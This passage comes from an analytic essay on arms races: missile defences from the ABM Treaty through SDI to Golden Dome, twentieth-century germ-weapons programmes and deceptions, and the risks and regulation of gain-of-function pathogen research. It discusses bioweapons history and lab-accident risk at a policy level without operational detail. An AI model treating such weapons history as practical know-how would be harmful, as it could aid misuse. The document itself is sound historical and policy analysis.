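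The first major contest between missiles and missile defences began in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union started building interceptors around Moscow. Some American analysts suspected that a much larger network, named after Tallinn, was also meant to stop missiles, but it turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. American officials justified a new kind of missile as the answer to these defences. It carried several warheads that could fly to separate targets, so a defender would run out of interceptors before the attacker ran out of warheads. Military planners also liked the design because it let them cover more targets without buying more missiles.

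In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors at two sites. A 1974 amendment cut this to 100 at one site. The treaty removed the main public justification for multiple warheads, but the United States continued installing them. Another 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. By 1975 the United States had three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union had begun to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles, the largest of which could carry ten.

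Multiple warheads made a first strike more attractive. If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. With ten warheads apiece, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the enemy's 1,000 missiles using only 200 of its own, leaving 800 in reserve. By the late 1970s, many American officials feared that Soviet missiles could do something like this to their land-based force. The United States had adopted multiple warheads to guarantee that it could retaliate, but once the Soviet Union copied them, they threatened that ability. Submarines and bombers still made American retaliation likely, so deterrence survived, but with both sides more heavily armed.

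### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Reagan announced research into a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil, so that the United States would no longer have to rely on retaliation. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It was to explore interceptors as well as lasers and particle beams in space.

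One of the Strategic Defense Initiative's most ambitious ideas was a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. A bomb exploding in space would make the rods around it emit narrow X-ray beams just before the blast destroyed the rods, and one bomb might hit many missiles. This defence against nuclear weapons would have required keeping more of them ready to explode in space. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, promoted the idea. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory tested it in underground explosions, but their early measurements overstated the beam's brightness and they never produced a usable weapon.

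Soviet leaders worried that such devices could also attack the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, describes a 1985 American report by Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, who calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire in minutes, so the only protection against them would again be the threat of retaliation. Physicists who advised the State Department agreed that lasers could be used against ground targets but thought nuclear weapons far more effective. This satisfied the Americans, but Gorbachev replied to similar assurances that states judge weapons by what they can do, which is the security dilemma.

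SDI never produced a workable defence (Podvig 2013), although its research on interceptors that collide with warheads contributed to later systems. The Soviet Union nevertheless took it seriously. It first responded in July 1985 by approving a wide range of research on ground-based and space-based defences, aiming to have the technology ready by 1995. Documents from a Soviet defence official's archive show that much of this work had begun earlier and that the arms industry used SDI to get more money for it. One project, the Skif space laser, dated from 1976. In May 1987, the Soviets launched an 80-ton test craft, but Gorbachev's government had already cancelled the craft's weapons experiments because they would have undermined his campaign against weapons in space. The craft failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific.

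By then the Soviet Union was turning to cheaper ways to defeat a shield. Engineers planned rocket motors that would burn for less time, giving interceptors less chance to hit a rising missile. Making the missiles spin would spread out a laser's heat, and decoys would draw fire away from real warheads. In one design, a missile would split into five to ten upper stages early in its flight, giving the shield more targets to hit. Most of these plans used proven technology. The Soviets kept the missile changes as contingency plans and never carried out most of them, because the United States had no shield to overcome. One exception was Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead, which reached flight tests by 1990. Russia's Avangard glide weapon, in service since 2019, descends from that work.

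On Podvig's evidence, SDI delayed arms agreements more than it produced them. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet Union offered far-reaching cuts in its missiles, but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. The following year it signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles that did not limit SDI. Podvig attributes the change partly to Soviet confidence in the countermeasures, which made it safer to negotiate. Westwick thinks Soviet fears, especially of attack from space, lasted at least two more years. Some people credit SDI with ending the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not win. The strong Soviet reaction is evidence that the programme gave the United States bargaining power. As the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." But whatever leverage SDI provided came from promises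 about a defence that did not exist.

### Golden Dome

The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to oppose a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for what is now called Golden Dome, a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. That May he promised to finish it within three years for $175 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

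The first stage is now much narrower. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would prioritise defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks meant to kill or coerce the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that this stage would combine existing systems by 2028, while a second stage would add new technologies by 2035. Protecting leaders could strengthen deterrence, because they have to survive to order retaliation. But Russia and China also have to plan for the second stage without knowing how far it will go.

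Cost is the largest obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts his programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand its design, though the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on that design. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, more than 60% of the CBO's figure is for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once. So many are needed because satellites in low orbits keep moving, and at any moment most are too far from a missile's launch site to help.

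By that estimate, the space interceptors cost more than $70 billion for each missile they could engage at the same time. Even if a missile cost an attacker $1 billion, the defender would have to spend about 70 times as much to offset it, so by Jervis's dollar test the attacker has a large advantage. Without the space interceptors, the CBO's system would cost $448 billion but would no longer meet the order's objectives.

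Nobody has yet shown that the orbiting interceptors work. Twelve contractors passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain. In November, a Senate committee's draft bill slashed the president's $17 billion request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money committed from the previous year's budget (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

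Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein has told lawmakers he will not put the space interceptors into production unless they are affordable. That is a clearer condition for stopping than the Manhattan Project or the missile build-up had. But it concerns only price, so production could go ahead even if Russia and China had already built enough extra missiles to cancel the protection.

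## Were the enemy germ weapons real?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war but not their manufacture, and many of the governments that joined it reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A government could therefore make germ weapons and call them a precaution against an enemy who was making them too. It was hard to check whether the enemy was making them, because a germ weapons laboratory can pass for a medical institute or a vaccine factory. A uranium separation plant is harder to hide, though Frisch and Peierls had supposed that one could escape notice.

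### Preparing for German germs

British fears of German germ warfare went back at least to 1934, when the journalist Wickham Steed published documents of doubtful authenticity that described German agents testing how bacteria spread in the London Underground and the Paris Métro. A better reason for suspicion was that German agents had infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies during the First World War. In 1940, Britain set up a small secret laboratory at Porton Down, its chemical weapons station, although it had almost no solid intelligence about German work.

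By 1943, the laboratory had made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax. Bombers were to scatter them over German pastures to kill livestock and reduce the meat supply. Britain never used the cakes and destroyed them after the war. Its tests of anthrax bombs contaminated the Scottish island of Gruinard so badly that the government did not declare it safe until 1990. The United States began its own programme in 1942, which employed about 4,000 people by the end of the war. In 1944, Churchill ordered 500,000 anthrax bombs from the Americans, but the war ended before their factory had filled any.

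Before the Normandy landings, some Allied officials feared that Germany's new flying bombs would carry germs or toxins, and the Allies prepared more than a million doses of a vaccine. The bombs that fell on London that June carried ordinary explosives. Allied investigators later found that Germany had no serious offensive programme. Hitler had allowed defensive research but forbidden offensive work, for reasons that remain unclear. Himmler wanted to go further, and an SS institute at Dachau studied mosquitoes, possibly as weapons, but Germany had nothing like the British or American effort.

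Germany had better evidence of an enemy programme than Britain did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two German intelligence officers who questioned Soviet prisoners of war about germ and gas weapons. Some of what they learned was wrong, but much of it was useful, and the Soviet programme was real. Germany still did not build germ weapons, while the countries that did had little evidence of an enemy programme.

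Britain could not have known of Hitler's order or relied on it. But it is hard to see how the cattle cakes protected anyone. Britain kept them secret, so they could not deter an attack, just as Germany's secret nerve agents could not. Britain could also already retaliate without them, using gas and ordinary bombs. The vaccine was a safer precaution because it would have protected soldiers without giving anybody a new weapon.

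The German threat ended in May 1945, but both countries continued their programs. George Merck, who had directed the American work, reported to the secretary of war that many countries, large and small, could develop germ weapons without great expense, perhaps under cover of medical research. He thought this was a reason to continue.

### Japan

Japan's programme was real. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, began experimenting on prisoners in occupied Manchuria in the early 1930s. His organisation, later called Unit 731, killed at least 3,000 people in experiments, and the army spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the deaths from these attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. During a campaign in 1942, the germs reportedly also killed more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers.

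According to the usual account, Ishii got the idea from an officer's report on the Geneva negotiations that led to the 1925 ban. He concluded that a weapon dreadful enough to ban must be worth having. He then toured Europe and America and came back claiming that the great powers were secretly preparing for germ warfare. Most were not, though France had done some work and the Soviet Union had just begun. Japanese officers later told American interrogators that their army had caught Soviet saboteurs in Manchuria carrying bottles of germs.

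This evidence comes largely from colleagues' recollections and from men who had reason to excuse their own crimes. The ban may well have drawn Ishii's attention to germ weapons, and the idea that others were building them probably helped him get money. The influence of foreign writing is harder to trace, since speculation about germ warfare was common between the wars. None of these influences explains why Japan used the weapons on China, which had no germ weapons to deter.

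The United States later gave Ishii and his subordinates immunity in exchange for their data from the Japanese programme. According to War on the Rocks, the data were of some benefit to American researchers working on biological agents and vaccines. The Soviet programme also used information from the Japanese one, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

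### Nixon's renunciation

The United States kept developing germ weapons for more than two decades after the war. State Department records show that in 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the country's chemical and biological programmes. On 25 November, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons and confine its biological research to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures.

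In the memorandum setting out his decision, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, Nixon kept a chemical arsenal to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. He therefore accepted the argument for deterring a weapon with the same kind of weapon, but did not think it applied to germs.

Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. He said publicly that germ weapons could have unpredictable and uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. Germ weapons were also too slow and unreliable for most military purposes.

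The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also argued that because germ weapons were cheap, an American programme would show poorer states how to threaten the kind of destruction that only nuclear powers could then cause. Merck had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same low cost. Meselson's reasoning seems better for a country that already had an overwhelming deterrent, since it had little to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and much to lose if others acquired one.

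Nixon also had political reasons. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism, and in 1968 a nerve agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep. Neither these reasons nor the military ones depended on the Soviet Union having no germ weapons, so Nixon could accept the first premise, that the threat was real, and still reject the third, that having germ weapons protects against them.

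Britain, which had already abandoned its own germ weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union resisted at first but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg reports that the final American and Soviet text dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspecting sites. States signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. Because it does not ban defensive research, states have continued to suspect one another's work on dangerous pathogens.

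### The Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, just before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a major expansion of its own germ weapons programme. It grew into the largest such programme any country has had, with 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. If ordered to prepare for war, some of the factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year.

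Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* calls this a "bioweapons gap". Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics, and Belfield attributes the expansion of the Soviet program partly to their mistaken belief that the United States would also cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention.

There is some evidence that Soviet officials believed the United States was still developing germ weapons. Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that it was, and that their country had to do the same. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the tour was superficial. Zilinskas adds that a 1970 article in an American army journal discussed weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Soviet officers could easily have mistaken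 it for a sign of official approval, because in their own country such an article would almost always have been one.

The belief was also hard to refute. If a visit showed that an American military laboratory was empty, Soviet advocates of the programme could say that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

### American deception

American agencies encouraged the mistake. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they sent messages claiming that the United States had secretly kept an offensive germ programme. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans, helped pass on this claim. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages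 only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a long history of the programme, published in 2012. Their book called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and said it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the book's finding that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so.

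Two years later, Leitenberg testified to Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists. He also noted that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the false reports, and that Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site where the secret American work could have been done.

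The omission is weak evidence, because those documents date from at least 15 years after the decision. The false messages arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, while Soviet officials were deciding what to do. Leitenberg's two conclusions are compatible if the messages led the Soviets to make more of one weapon but did not cause the programme. Even so, the Americans took a foolish risk by telling their main rival that they still had the weapon, when they had just given it up partly to discourage others from building it.

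### Fear or institutional interest?

The Soviet programme began in 1928, before a threat had appeared, which suggests that fear of American cheating was not its main cause. Leitenberg points out that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy then, and that no other country had such a programme. *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) allows that France may have had one at the time, but a French programme would hardly explain the Soviet decision. Zilinskas traces the Soviet interest to Russia's own experience. Disease had caused more casualties than weapons in its three most recent wars. Its army had also suffered German gas attacks and set up a chemical weapons agency, whose director promoted germ weapons as well.

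The targets of the Soviet germ weapons also do not fit very well with a fear of American ones. The aircraft that were to deliver the Soviet weapons could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China, whose forces had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 in a conflict unrelated to American germ weapons.

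Zilinskas gives more weight to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Soviet biology lagged far behind Western biology, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several of the scientists said that he had no personal interest in germ weapons.

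His military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme. Some defence ministry officials thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary now that Soviet nuclear forces were growing. Nixon had ended the American programme for much the same reasons, and his decision may have strengthened their case. Reports that the Americans were secretly continuing would have helped Smirnov answer these critics. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get funding, and outsiders had no way to check its claims. Senior intelligence officials probably knew the American programme had ended.

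Fear of American germ weapons therefore seems to have helped win the argument for the Soviet programme more than it prompted that argument. But Zilinskas had to infer much of this, because the records of the decision are still secret and none of the scientists he interviewed had clearance to know how the leadership made it. Soviet officers may have sincerely feared what the Americans could do with genetic engineering in a few years, even if they doubted that a secret American programme already existed. That fear would have been a reason for defensive research and monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the Soviets designed factories to make thousands of tons of germ agents.

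The programme endangered Soviet citizens too. In 1937, a scientist working on a plague vaccine infected himself without knowing it and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat.

Secrecy made the weapons useless as a deterrent. In 1938, the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons against an enemy who used them first. His colleagues thought this a gross indiscretion, because the Soviet Union was claiming that only capitalist states had such weapons. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, a similar announcement would have admitted to breaking it. The weapons could still have surprised an enemy, but the stockpiles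 in 1990 contained only natural strains, despite nearly two decades of genetic research.

Soviet leaders found the programme very hard to stop. In 1986, the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, but documents at the National Security Archive show that officials decided to go on hiding the programme. British and American leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev's government about it as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew of the programme but denied it, and the military often lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officers in charge. Talks on opening the military laboratories to foreign inspectors collapsed in 1996, and nobody outside Russia knows whether the offensive work ever completely ended.

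### What the United States gained and lost

The strongest objection to Nixon's decision is that it made cheating more rewarding. A secret weapon is more useful when the other side has stopped studying how to make it, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners were attracted partly by the prospect of technological surprise. The United States gave up its weapons without securing inspections, and its intelligence on the Soviet programme was so poor that, for most of the next two decades, it did not know how large the violation was.

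But keeping American germ weapons probably would not have prevented the Soviet expansion. They had not stopped the Soviet Union from maintaining a programme before 1969, and if the United States had kept them, Smirnov could have pointed the generals to a real American programme instead of making false claims about one. The United States lost the ability to retaliate with germs, but this mattered little while it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its allies in Europe were in more danger because Soviet weapons could reach them, but American germ weapons would not have protected them from infection.

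The United States gained a treaty that banned germ weapons, though the treaty had no means of enforcement, and it stopped adding to the knowledge that others could copy. Much of that knowledge had already leaked. Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, wrote two books that helped the Soviet programme, and Pentagon reports revealed details of American bomb designs. At least one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American model. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. In 2001, far too late, the American government reclassified many of the old documents.

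The later Soviet programme apparently did less to spread the danger. Leitenberg found almost no sign that its weapons or methods reached other countries, and the United States did not restart its own germ weapons work when it learned the truth about the Soviet programme.

| Programme | Premise 1: the threat is real and near | Premise 4: building does not hasten or spread the danger | Premise 7: the effort stops if its reason disappears |
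|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940–45 | False of Germany | Doubtful: it shared its work with the United States, whose methods later spread | False: work continued after Germany's defeat |
| United States, 1942–69 | False of Germany; true of Japan and the Soviet Union | False: Soviet scientists used American research and designs | False in 1945; Nixon later stopped although the Soviet threat remained |
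| Japan, 1930s–1945 | Mostly false: Soviet work was real, but China had no germ weapons | False: the United States and the Soviet Union used its data | Untested: defeat ended the programme |
| Soviet Union, 1928–71 | False at the start; true once Japan and the United States had programmes | Uncertain: Japanese officers cited alleged Soviet sabotage | False: the programme never depended on one enemy |
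| Soviet Union, after 1971 | False of the United States | Mostly true, as far as anyone knows | False: it survived the end of the American programme and the Cold War |

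## Has research on dangerous pathogens made defence better?

The Biological Weapons Convention left defensive research legal. The build-first argument for such research is that the surest way to learn what a weapon or a pandemic could do may be to make the weapon or pathogen and study it. For instance, a vaccine that works against ordinary anthrax may fail against an altered strain, and nobody can be sure without testing it on that strain. The knowledge gained is supposed to protect people, so the third premise holds only if it leads to better vaccines, drugs or warnings than they could have had without it.

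The threat is plausible. In the final forecasts from the tournament on long-run risks, which Clancy reproduces, the median specialist gave an 8% chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and a 5% chance that a non-engineered one would. The median generalist put both chances between 1.5% and 1.7%.

### Copying the enemy's weapons

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet that it feared was for sale. A Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada, which made only harmless bacteria, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to produce an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine would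 stop it, because Russia had not supplied a sample.

The government said all three projects complied with the convention, but its own officials had disagreed about the bomblet. The treaty lets states keep germs in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its clause on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception, and bans anything designed to use germs for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Critics thought this ban plainly covered the bomblet. Defenders replied that a test model without a fuse was not designed for hostile use. The treaty's wording allows either reading, though the anthrax project fits the exception for protective work more easily than the bomblet does.

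The secrecy of the projects probably did more harm than the doubt about their legality. The United States had left them out of its yearly declarations under the treaty, and six weeks before the disclosure it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the bomblet in the 1990s would have had better evidence of American cheating than the KGB ever had. The Nevada factory did show that purchases for such a plant could go unnoticed. It is hard to judge what the other work added to American defences, because most of the results are secret.

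### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the disclosure, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores, first to American news organisations and later to two senators. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. They belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used to test vaccines.

The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill for the 2001 anthrax letters. Hatfill, a former Army scientist, turned out to be innocent and received a settlement of about $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's defence laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators suggested that he feared for the future of his vaccine programme and wanted to show that the country needed it.

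The case against Ivins never went to trial. The main scientific evidence was a set of rare genetic variants in the spores, which the FBI traced to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011, a National Academies committee found this evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. It concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. More than 100 people also had access to the flask or to material grown from it. The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory that held the Ames strain is therefore stronger than the evidence against Ivins.

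If the FBI was right, the worst germ attack in modern American history came from the programme meant to prevent one. The government responded by greatly expanding that programme. By 2008, according to the congressional commission report *World at Risk*, about 400 American facilities and nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous agents. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to making germ weapons has been acquiring laboratory skill, more than getting materials. Defensive research gives people that skill, so expanding the research increases the number who could carry out an attack, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy.

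### Making bird flu spread

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. That year, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board at first asked them to leave out key details but changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year, and the government issued new rules shortly after they resumed, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

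The experiments showed that H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which some virologists had doubted. Supporters also expected that knowing the mutations would guide surveillance and vaccine choice.

The most thorough assessment is a 2016 report of more than 1,000 pages that the National Institutes of Health commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It found that some of these experiments gave information that no other method could, especially about which mutations cause a virus to spread. But this information was of limited use for surveillance, because countries collected too few samples from animals, often sequenced them late, and could not assume that a mutation would have the same effect in a different strain. The experiments helped vaccine development mostly indirectly. American health officials score animal flu viruses on about ten traits when they decide which ones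 to make trial vaccines against, and known mutations affect some of the scores.

The experiments have produced some benefit, but much less than early warning of a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long pressed for tighter controls, and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that safer research would do more for public health at the same cost. Their claim is hard to prove because nobody has run the two programmes side by side. But the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to create the new danger. The surveillance benefit also depends on sampling networks that would be worth building even without the experiments.

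### How likely is an accident?

In 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby published the best-known estimate of the risk that this research would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections of workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Using models of how flu spreads, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory working on a contagious new flu. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic. Allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

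Fouchier replied that average figures did not apply to his laboratory, where staff used extra barriers, were vaccinated and would go into quarantine after an exposure. He calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

Fouchier's figure is very hard to believe because it multiplies together the reductions from several safeguards, as if each would fail independently. A single mistake can defeat many safeguards at once. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent colleagues anthrax they wrongly thought was dead, so dozens of people handled it without the usual protection. That year, the CDC also discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also rough, because it rests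 on only four infections and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread as well between people.

The wide range of these estimates matters for the fifth premise, that the new danger is smaller than the one removed. If natural flu pandemics kill an average of 300,000 people a year, reducing that toll by less than 1% would be enough to outweigh a laboratory's risk at the low estimate, but even preventing every natural flu pandemic would not be enough at the high estimate.

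Natural viruses that escape from laboratories can spread to the public. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections led to an outbreak that killed one person. A flu virus that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether Covid-19 began with an infected animal or in a Wuhan laboratory remains disputed. If it began with a laboratory accident, research meant to prevent pandemics may have caused one that killed millions of people.

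### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after the CDC's accidents, the American government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review, which only a handful of projects ever went through. Critics thought the review's scope was too narrow. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that an advisory board was proposing to extend it to work on less lethal pathogens, because Covid had shown that a virus with a low fatality rate could still devastate the world.

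The Biden administration adopted broader rules in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave them an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (COGR, an association of research universities). On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days (University of Minnesota, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*), so nobody found out how well the 2024 rules worked. NIH then suspended projects that might qualify. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly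 and is treatable.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It covers every biological agent instead of a fixed list. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, or re-creating an extinct one. A new independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

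The policy rejects the build-first argument for the most dangerous experiments, but a footnote partly restores it by having reviewers weigh any contribution to medical defences against the possible harm, so the ban's real scope depends on the reviewers. Lipsitch thinks the rules could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objects that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief would rather see investment in safer facilities and training, as CIDRAP reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

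The paused tuberculosis projects lend some support to the microbiologists' complaint. A rule that treats a slow, treatable disease like a pandemic flu will stop useful work without making anyone much safer. The policy also does not ban some dangerous work, including the design of pathogens purely on a computer and privately funded experiments, which could not be banned without new legislation.

One passage of the policy gives government agencies 120 days to issue instructions, and another gives them 180. The earlier deadline passed on 17 November. In *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with notices up to 16 November, Harvard Medical School still told researchers to watch for guidance and listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

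### Defences that create no new threat

The response to Covid showed that defenders can do a lot without making a pathogen first. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and NIH designed a vaccine from it within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Messenger RNA vaccines like this one carry instructions for making a piece of the virus, so the designers needed the virus's sequence but not the virus itself. They also relied on years of earlier research into stabilising a protein from related coronaviruses. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

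Vaccines still took most of 2020 to test, and a fast-moving or deliberately released pathogen could kill many people in that time. Other defences work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Good respirators filter out particles whatever they contain, and reusable ones can be stored for years. In March 2020, though, the American stockpile held only about 1% of the masks officials expected to need in a severe pandemic.

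Wastewater monitoring can give warning before patients reach a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although no cases of paralysis had been reported there, and health officials offered booster doses to the city's young children. Most monitoring looks for known diseases. Sequencing everything in a sample could also reveal an unfamiliar or engineered pathogen, but it costs more, and a rare virus is easy to miss among so much other genetic material.

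Germicidal light kills microbes in the air. One kind, far-ultraviolet, barely penetrates skin or eyes, so it may be safe in occupied rooms. Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that it removed more than 98% of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within five minutes. Results in ordinary buildings are less certain. A trial of an older kind of ultraviolet lamp in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, perhaps because residents also caught infections in rooms without lamps. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms that use them need ventilation.

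Governments can also make an attack harder. In November 2026, the NIH released guidance that will require the scientists it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening rules. The requirement starts in July 2027.

None of these measures can show whether an existing vaccine would stop a particular altered strain, which is what the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to know in 2001. There is a reasonable case for a small amount of such testing, under outside supervision, when good intelligence shows that an enemy has the strain. The case is much weaker for creating threats that nobody else is known to have, because general defences would protect against those too and also help against natural diseases. But governments do not always pay for the safer option. In August 2025, three months after pausing gain-of-function research, the American health department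 cancelled 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

### Mirror life

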